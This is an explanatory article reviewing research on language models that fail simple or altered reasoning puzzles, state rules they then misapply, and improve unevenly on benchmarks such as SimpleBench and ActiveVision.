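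Another unpuzzle describes two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left. There are five ducks, but o1 gave the original riddle's answer of three and justified this by saying that the chicken was a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

Malek and colleagues found leftovers from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Of those 38, 22 closely matched the original solution and gave a wrong answer, and six gave the right answer. In the chameleon puzzle, o1 repeated the original argument, which uses remainders after division by three to show that the chameleons cannot all become the same colour. That argument could not rule out maroon, so o1 answered "yes" without showing how they could all become maroon.

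### Easy tasks made longer

The same study included generated tasks that can be made longer without requiring a new method. In one, the model had to choose which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. o1 was always right when the formula had up to four levels of brackets, but only 35% of the time with up to twelve levels. Guessing would score 25%. In a travel task, the model had to plan a trip through at least eight of 20 cities within a budget. With five attempts at each trip, o1 succeeded on 75% of them, DeepSeek R1 on 5% and GPT-4o on none.

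Counting accuracy declined in the same way. With five attempts, o1 could nearly always count six different words at once in a passage of a few hundred words, but it succeeded less than 40% of the time on much longer passages.

A model can fail a task with many steps even if it knows the method. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). This cannot explain the errors on unpuzzles, which take only a step or two.

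### Alice's brothers and sisters

Models can also fail a short problem that nobody has altered. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a template called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

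The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus. Most other models stayed below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

Three control questions kept the description of Alice's family but changed the final question: how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1, the same answer as the original). Models that had failed almost completely on the original question did well on these, and the large swings between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore handle the family relations and the addition separately, but often failed to combine them from the brother's point of view.

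Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly all the original versions but did badly on a new version that named both Alice and her brother Bob. They suspect that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data, although a month leaves little time for that. To show that leakage could produce this pattern, they trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still failed the version with Bob.

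Reasoning models did better. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. On a wider set of variants, o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, and their scores changed little when the numbers in the puzzle changed. But DeepSeek R1's scores still varied widely, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its reasoning scored 0.3% on the friends version, despite scoring 94% on a test of competition mathematics.

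### Did the model assume a typing error?

Models may answer altered puzzles wrongly because they match the text to a memorised template and do not reason about what it says. Or they may assume that the user mistyped a famous puzzle, and answer the intended one. The second explanation is reasonable for some edits. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) changes a problem about two cars driving towards each other so that they drive in opposite directions, and still asks how many hours they will take to meet. The intended answer is that they never meet, but the question assumes that they will, so a teacher might well suspect a mistake. The second explanation is not reasonable for the locker puzzle, because nobody would leave out 98 people by accident.

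Yan and colleagues used 158 pairs of problems in Chinese to test whether models give the standard answer because they take the alteration for a typing error. On average, models scored 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. When the prompt stated that the problem was correct and told the model to follow its literal meaning, the gap was still 47 points. o1 improved more than most, from 30% to 41% on the altered problems. If the models had mainly been correcting supposed mistakes, the added instructions should have helped much more.

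However, the guarantee is an imperfect test. It confirms that the problem is correct but doesn't mention that it differs from a famous one, so it may not help a model that has missed the change. Giving the models examples of altered problems first also helped only slightly. On the original problems, the guarantee cut Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy from 82% to 44%, and the researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance by disputing what "fair" means in a question about a fair game.

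Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, read what reasoning models wrote before answering and found that some models did treat part of the prompt as a mistake. One prompt included an explicit statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Another prompt described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile. The model changed this to "temporarily infertile", which turned the question into a famous one about how rabbits multiply.

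The researchers then checked separately whether a model's reasoning included the change and whether its answer was correct. On 80 altered puzzles, the early reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B reflected the altered condition in 96% of replies, but only 38% of those replies reached the right answer. Missing the change therefore accounted for few of this model's errors. On altered mathematics problems, the best of three hints, which told the model that there were no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions, raised its accuracy from about 30% to between 40% and 43%, compared with 73% to 86% on the original problems.

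*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and instructions of this kind gave similar gains. Telling five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions raised their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Some of the variants have debatable answers, though. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet, apparently because the dog is bald.

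### Tests of 2026 models

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The table shows four of the models. Its last column gives the share of the original riddles that each model could complete nearly word for word from the first 40% of the text.

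| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | not reported |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The models treated the riddle as a trick question in 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. But memorisation does not make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same share of the riddles, yet Gemini got 86% of the altered ones right and Claude only 35%.

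Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since nearly everything that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. The wording also encourages the mistake, because asking "How is this possible?" about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday implies that something needs explaining. People did much better with the same wording, but few of them can have known the riddles well. They solved only half of the real ones, and the researchers excluded answers from anyone who reported already knowing a riddle. A fairer comparison would use people who had memorised the standard answers.

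An older experiment suggests that people would still do better. In 2024, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* altered a trick question from a psychological test and found that the accuracy of five models fell from 99% on average to 5% at best, while human accuracy fell by only 14%.

None of the nine models in the riddle test used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. Earlier results conflict on whether more reasoning would have helped. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that o3 solved 60% of their altered puzzles and GPT-4o, which does not reason first, solved 30%, but the two models may differ in other ways that affect the scores. Jang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, which is a better test of reasoning's effect, although their 80 puzzles came from only ten basic ideas. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 68%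 to 37% for Qwen3-32B and from 73% to 53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of how Claude Opus 4.6 would do with reasoning on, or of how the stronger models released since would do.

### Accounting for the error

Missing information explains almost none of these errors, because the altered puzzles contain everything needed to solve them.

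A missing ability explains some of these errors. Even in the new settings, o1 got 41% of the trivial questions wrong, so familiar wording was not its only difficulty. Models that failed every version of the Alice problem may also have been unable to solve it, although many could do the separate steps when given control questions.

The best explanation for the stronger models' errors is that they have the ability to solve these puzzles but do not use it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the load was within the boat's limit, then planned as if it were not. GPT-4 solved the Alice problem reliably with one set of numbers and almost never with another, though the method is the same. Qwen3-32B usually mentioned the altered condition in its reasoning but did not base its answer on it. "Matching a template" fairly describes many of these replies, but this does not show that the models cannot reason about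 such puzzles, since the same models often solve them in another setting or with other numbers.

Some models did answer a different question on purpose, because they wrote in their reasoning that the user must have made a mistake. But telling models to take the text literally had only a small effect, which suggests that this explains a minority of the errors. It also doesn't fit o1's answer about the ducks well, since a model that thought "chicken" was a typing error would have had no reason to invent a duck with that nickname. To test the explanation, a researcher could compare edits that a user might make by accident, such as one wrong digit, with edits that nobody would make by accident, such as removing 98 people. If models mainly assume typing errors, they should do much better on the second kind.

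## Explaining a concept correctly and then failing to apply it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that a load was within a boat's limit and then planned as if the load were too heavy. Language models can also state a general rule correctly and then break it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", but GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, its answer indicated that they do not.

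"Soft" sounds more like "frost" and "lost", which ended the second and fourth lines, than like "out", so the model may have followed the nearest lines instead of the scheme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

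A teacher can't check every use of a concept, but a few questions usually show whether a pupil has understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake.

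They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone set is a smallest set of examples that, among all the interpretations people have, only *f*\* labels without error.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would then be enough to test someone's understanding, because only people who understand haikus would say no. But a model that classifies any three-line poem with seven syllables in the middle line as a haiku would also pass this test, even though it would wrongly accept a 4-7-4 poem.

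A model has potemkin understanding if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every example *x* in a keystone set, but *f* ≠ *f*\*. Each example on which the two differ is a potemkin. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. A model that can misunderstand them in other ways may pass without understanding them.

This argument is sound, but the definition doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstanding. If a model knows the 5-7-5 pattern but miscounts one syllable, the error counts as a potemkin. By the same standard, a poet who miscounts a line doesn't understand what a haiku is. In the terms used for people, every failure of performance is counted as a failure of competence.

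### Defining 32 concepts and using them

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

- **Classifying** meant judging whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. The examples for biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a majority of three psychologists decided whether each post showed a particular bias.
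- **Generating** meant writing an example under extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Editing** meant changing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing gives the right classification half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make a rate of 1 match guessing. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give the classifying rate as 0.44, but the rates listed there for the seven models average 0.55.

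A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post halves all the rates, which gives about 20% for generating and editing, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rates. The table shows the plain error rates, averaged over the seven models.

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
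|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The highest rate is for generating examples in game theory, where the tasks required much more than understanding a concept. One task was to construct a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with a specified probability, which takes some algebra even for someone who understands equilibria. For symmetric games, another constraint was that no number could appear twice across both players' payoffs. This is impossible as worded, because both players in a symmetric game receive the same payoff whenever they choose the same action.

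When the models only had to recognise examples from game theory, they were wrong 21% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was wrong 9% of the time. Much of the gap between defining and using these concepts therefore comes from the difficulty of the task. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the results, since completing a rhyme is easy.

The researchers also considered whether a definition alone is too weak a test. They simulated longer tests that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then counted a model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. The longer tests improved the results only modestly. But the ten-question standard is strict, because a model that is right 90% of the time would answer ten questions in a row correctly only about 35% of the time.

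### Whether models agree with their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might still have a consistent idea of it, like the pupil who always writes 5-8-5 haikus. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. Each model then judged, in a separate query, whether each item it had produced was an instance of the concept. The researchers again doubled the error rate, so 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than guessing.

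The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each rejected its own intended answer in almost a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03, a contradiction rate of about 2%.

The reasoning models were therefore highly consistent, but this doesn't show that they understood the concepts. DeepSeek-R1 still got about a quarter of the classifications wrong. A model that writes its own examples can choose easy ones, and one that consistently misunderstood a concept would also score near 0.

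A second automated test used questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers in separate queries. It also graded versions of those answers to which it had added a subtle error. The models gave the wrong verdict 31% of the time, which the researchers report as a potemkin rate of 0.62.

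In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. The grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but then did not agree with its own answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate of 0.62 a lower bound, because a model can also approve a wrong answer without the test detecting it. The rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every wrong verdict comes from a misunderstanding. A model might instead overlook a subtle error in a long answer, or fail to introduce the error in the first place.

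Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts taken from existing benchmarks. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. The 2025 test used a reversed scale, on which these results are 0.11 and 0.33. Their average is 0.22, the same as in the 2025 test.

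The match may be a coincidence, because the concepts and prompts differed and the ten models still included GPT-4o. But it doesn't suggest that newer models give consistent answers more often.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often the models repeated mistakes that doctors had identified in medical conversations. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, so more agreement is not always better. With only ten models, this is weak evidence of a general pattern, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it.

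### Do stating and applying a rule use separate pathways?

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Yet it could explain how to compare decimals, and correctly compared the same two numbers as an example. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that it occurs because models learn to describe procedures and to carry them out in separate, unconnected pathways.

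According to Zhang, this has three causes. A token's embedding mixes all the contexts in which the token appears, the layers store patterns instead of calculating exactly, and training treats a description of a method and a worked calculation as two unrelated pieces of text to predict. Some evidence supports the first cause. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". This fits the finding that neurons associated with dates contribute to the error in a later Llama model.

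The main evidence for separate pathways comes from 250 arithmetic problems. Zhang wrote each one as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), as an equation, and as a sentence about a worker making parts. Llama 2 7B's internal representations of the instructions formed one group, well away from those of the equations and the worker sentences, which were closer to each other.

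This shows that the model represents different kinds of text differently, which we would expect whether or not it could do arithmetic. The instructions contain different words from the equations, and the other two forms both include the result. The equations were also already complete, so the model did not have to calculate anything. Zhang did not change any internal state, for example by activation patching, to see whether the answer changed. A useful control would be a task that the model can both explain and do reliably. If the same separation appeared there, it could not be the cause of the failures.

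Zhang also argues that a model cannot multiply exactly without writing out steps, because multiplication lies outside the circuit class TC⁰. This is a mistake, like the similar claim about counting letters, because TC⁰ circuits can multiply whole numbers.

The paper extends its argument to the "reversal curse". In a test of celebrity facts, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of the reverse questions, which gave the mother's name and asked for her son. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models reverse such facts without difficulty when the prompt contains them. The failure therefore comes from how a model stores facts during training, not from an inability to apply the rule that if a woman is a man's mother, he is her son.

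Zhang's evidence shows that a model can explain a calculation correctly and still get it wrong, but not that separate pathways are the reason or that the problem is unavoidable. The analysis excludes models that use tools or write out their reasoning. Zhang predicts that the separation will persist in reasoning models but did not test this.

### People who can't follow their own explanations

Another objection in the LessWrong post is that people memorise definitions without being able to apply them. Many students can recite that a Shakespearean sonnet is in iambic pentameter (lines of ten syllables, alternating unstressed and stressed) but could not write one. If so, a correct definition does not show that a person understands a concept, and a model that gives one and then fails to apply it is failing in a way that people do too.

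Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the benchmark's tasks to people. This is a serious weakness, because the tasks may be hard even for someone who understands the concepts. The researchers respond to this concern with examples of failures that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Each example is convincing, but the researchers selected them for that purpose, so they don't show how often people would fail. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models. Testing this would require giving the same tasks to people who had first defined each concept correctly.

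*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes a position between the two. In people, the abilities to explain a task and to do it are imperfectly linked, but the principles they use to explain it normally also guide how they do it. This link seems to be weaker in models, and the paper suggests that they may have a different kind of understanding rather than an illusion of it.

### Tests of models from 2026

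The seven models in the original benchmark are long out of date, and there appears to be no published rerun on current ones. The closest substitute uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) added five tasks for each puzzle. A model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs follow it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

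On 400 public puzzles, five models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five extra tasks only 21% to 58% of the time. Some of this drop occurs because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all five on 58% of the puzzles, compared with the 40% expected if its results on the five tasks were unrelated.

Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. The program and the wrong answer agreed only 21.1% of the time, which they call direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. But a correct program always conflicts with a wrong answer. The two sometimes agreed only because the researchers counted a program as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own examples, and some of these programs failed on other grids.

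A more informative measure is how often a model got another task wrong after writing a correct program. The table gives these rates, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Judging a pair | Creating a pair | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17% | 22% | 14% |

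Most of these rates are much lower than in the 2025 benchmark. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ and the models had probably seen the public puzzles in training. Still, the gap between stating a rule and using it was fairly small for the best models, even though most of them ran with little reasoning.

On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. They mostly failed to find the rule, since they wrote a correct program for only 6% to 25% of the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 64% of the time and a correct program 25% of the time, so it could often apply a rule that it could not state in full, which is the reverse of a potemkin. But the program was a harder test, because it had to work on many grids, while the grid answer had to be right for only one.

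In another experiment, Beger and colleagues tested how much of the gap between explaining a concept and applying it was ordinary inconsistency. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. The model failed at least one task in 25.5% of trials when it did each task once more, and failed at least once in 20.2% of trials when it did a single task five times. So most of the failures would have appeared without any change of task.

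Reasoning helped with both stating and using the rules. When Beger and colleagues turned off Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, its success rate fell from 67% to 48% at writing the program and from 88% to 66% at repairing a faulty pair.

A model can also make the right observation while reasoning and then ignore it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified. Sometimes a model noted the flaw in a definition while reasoning and accepted the definition anyway. Both reasoning models accepted 78 false definitions that at least one other model rejected. The researchers selected these 78 cases to study how reasoning can fail, so the cases do not show that reasoning makes models worse overall.

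### Why a model breaks a rule it can state

The models had usually just given the correct definition, so missing information explains few of these failures. The Reddit posts are a partial exception, because a short post may not contain enough information to tell whether its writer has a particular bias.

Some models may have interpreted the task differently than intended. A model that accepts a definition with a missing phrase may be judging the definition's intended meaning. A model and a psychologist may also disagree about how strong a bias has to be before it counts. But a different interpretation can't explain why a model asked for a rhyme gives a word that doesn't rhyme.

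The most likely explanation for many of the failures to construct games is that the model couldn't do the calculations. Defining an equilibrium takes one sentence, but constructing a game with a specified equilibrium takes several steps of calculation. A model can understand what an equilibrium is and still be unable to carry out those steps, so these failures are poor evidence of potemkin understanding.

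The failed rhyme is better explained by an ability that GPT-4o had but didn't use. It could state the rhyme scheme and tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, yet it chose a word that broke the scheme. One poem doesn't show how often GPT-4o made this mistake. The model may also have been unable to apply both pieces of knowledge at once without writing anything down. A tester could ask it to name the word that the gap must rhyme with, list some candidates, and then choose. If it succeeded on many poems this way, it would have the ability but need to write out the steps to use it.

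Research on how models reason about other people's minds also gives this explanation some support. A model might recognise that a shopper can't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, but still predict that she won't buy it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, a Llama model recognised what characters knew or believed 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this. The paper describes the gap as partially recoverable, so at least some of these errors were probably not due to a missing ability, unless the interventions that narrowed it taught the models something new. On a second benchmark the gap never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the task, which counts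 against a single cause such as separate pathways for stating and applying rules.

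## Whether simple errors disappear as models improve

Newer models make several of the errors described so far less often than older ones. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander publicly debated how far this progress would go.

### Marcus's lists and Alexander's reply

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had failed. GPT-2 could only continue text, so each problem was the start of a passage. In one passage, two trophies were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of failures by GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. In one example, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the passage with "You are now dead."

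Alexander, in *My Bet* (2022), described a recurring cycle in which a new model impresses people, a critic finds trivial tasks that it fails, and a bigger model of the same kind then does those tasks. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of Marcus's problems that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. It got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly they are marked, and Alexander scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the rest. He also tried similar problems of his own, to check that OpenAI had not just added Marcus's examples by hand. He later asked a five-year-old the same questions, and the child scored 73%, compared with 63% for the model.

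Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus expected "English". Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess for the next word. When he wrote instead about the first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English", so it had originally been doing a different task from the one Marcus meant.

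Replying the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models were probably more likely to get any given example right, but saw "zero qualitative change". In his view, they had only learned from more text how people put words together, and still lacked any model of how the world works. He offered to bet that if OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 had basically the same architecture and more data, he and Davis would need only a day with it to find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

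Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find many failures in GPT-4. He disagreed about where the trend was heading, and gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as one possible standard.

### Retesting the same problems

Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only problems that an older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. It will get about 50 of them wrong. If a tester asks the same model those 50 again, it will get about 25 right and seem to have improved, although it hasn't changed.

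When Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions on the newer version, the improvement was much smaller. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and got some old questions right, but it did worse on others. Marcus and Davis's original evidence was also limited. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they used someone else's account to try about 150 examples. Marcus wrote that such a small test could produce only "a pretty good hunch".

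In 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave GPT-4 all 15 problems, and it answered every one correctly. This is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 70% chance on each problem would get all 15 right only about 0.5% of the time. Others objected that the problems were famous by then and that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 on them. The reader reworded a couple, and GPT-4 still got them right, which is some evidence against this objection, but a couple of problems are too few to settle it.

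Marcus kept finding failures. In early 2025, he asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of every US state, and it left several out. Someone else gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI already sold to subscribers, and it listed all 50. A failure in a free chatbot may therefore be weak evidence about the best model available at the time.

### Three ways to fix an error

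A model may now solve a problem it used to fail because it has become better at that whole kind of problem. Its developer may instead have trained it on the published example, as may have happened with counting the r's in "strawberry". Or the model may still have the weakness but get around it by writing out intermediate steps or using a tool such as a calculator.

To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs new, unpublished problems of the same kind. The model should attempt them once under normal conditions and once with tools switched off and an instruction to answer immediately. The table shows the result to expect under each explanation.

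| What changed | Published problem | New problem, with steps and tools | New problem, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved generally | Right | Right | Right |
| The model trained on the example | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The model works around the weakness | Right | Right | Wrong |

In practice, the results will be success rates over many problems and will seldom be this clear. The older model should be tested on the same new problems, including those it can solve, to avoid the flaw that Davis found. The new problems should also differ from the published one in more than names and numbers, because a model trained on thousands of near-copies could solve another near-copy.

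A workaround may be good enough for the user, as a spreadsheet is for an accountant. The underlying weakness still matters when the workaround is unavailable, as in a voice conversation where the model has to reply at once, or when the workaround fails unnoticed. In 2022, people were excited that GPT-3 did better on reasoning problems when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Davis tried this with a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow must be born, which takes nine months, and answered "nine months".

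### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

A benchmark that keeps most of its questions private is better evidence of a trend than a famous list of questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. Only ten are public, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). In *Simple Bench* (2024), the benchmark's creator, Philip, wrote that English speakers could score over 90% while leading models scored under 50%. The team later tested nine people, who averaged 83.7%.

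| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 version | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |

The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard. Doroshenko recorded Claude Fable 5's score in a newsletter, and the latest figure comes from Tabbit, a browser company that copied the leaderboard on 8 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, almost level with Claude Fable 5.1.

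Each question has six options, so random guessing would get about 17% right. GPT-4o did barely better, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. A model can do worse than guessing on trick questions because they include a tempting wrong answer.

Newer models sometimes scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-4o scored below GPT-4 Turbo's 25.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, below GPT-5's 56.7%. The SimpleBench team hypothesised, but did not test, that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning.

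Training on published examples can't easily explain the rise in scores, because so few of the questions are public. But we can't tell how much of the rise comes from general improvement and how much from writing out steps, because there are no matching scores for immediate answers. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces the standard prompt, which tells a model to think step by step before it answers, and the o-series models do this without being told.

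The scores also don't yet show that models have overtaken people. The nine participants each answered 25 questions, and chance alone could move the average of those 225 answers by about five percentage points in either direction. The best model leads by only three. If the original estimate of over 90% was more accurate, the models are still behind. The highest human score on the leaderboard is 95.4%. The safest conclusion is that the best models went from about half the human score to roughly the human average in two years.

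### Following a rope through a picture

SimpleBench contains only text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a test whose tasks require looking back at a picture repeatedly. One task is to follow a rope through its crossings and list the labelled points along it. Another is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and a third is to find the two openings in a maze that a path connects. The test has 17 kinds of task with five pictures each, for a total of 85 questions.

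Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5 solved nine questions (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three (3.5%). The other four models scored between 2.4% and 8.2%. With so few correct answers, the differences between models mean little. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 got two questions right whether or not it was given the pictures.

The marking was strict, so a count of 11 instead of 12 earned nothing. On the tasks that required listing stops along a route, no model completed a single route correctly. Near misses do not explain this, because the models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. When counting, the models tended to stop too early, and they missed a larger share of the objects as the number grew. When asked to list the differences between two panels, some models answered "none" nearly every time.

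Extra reasoning hardly helped. Switching GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest reasoning setting raised its score by eight percentage points but cost nearly 100 times as much per question. Spending 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its score.

Letting the models write and run their own image-analysis programs helped far more. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, and GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6%. This seems to work around the weakness rather than remove it. The programs did best on tasks that reduce to measuring and matching shapes, and all three agents tested scored zero on counting the closed loops in a tangle.

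Using programs as a workaround also depended on the visual ability it was meant to replace. In one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for part of the path. Claude drew the resulting route over the picture and accepted it, though a person would have seen at a glance that it ran through a hedge. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes on each question.

ActiveVision tests vision, so these scores have little bearing on errors with text, such as the car wash question. The pictures are also synthetic. An image generator made them look like photographs, but the high human scores suggest they were still clear enough to answer questions about.

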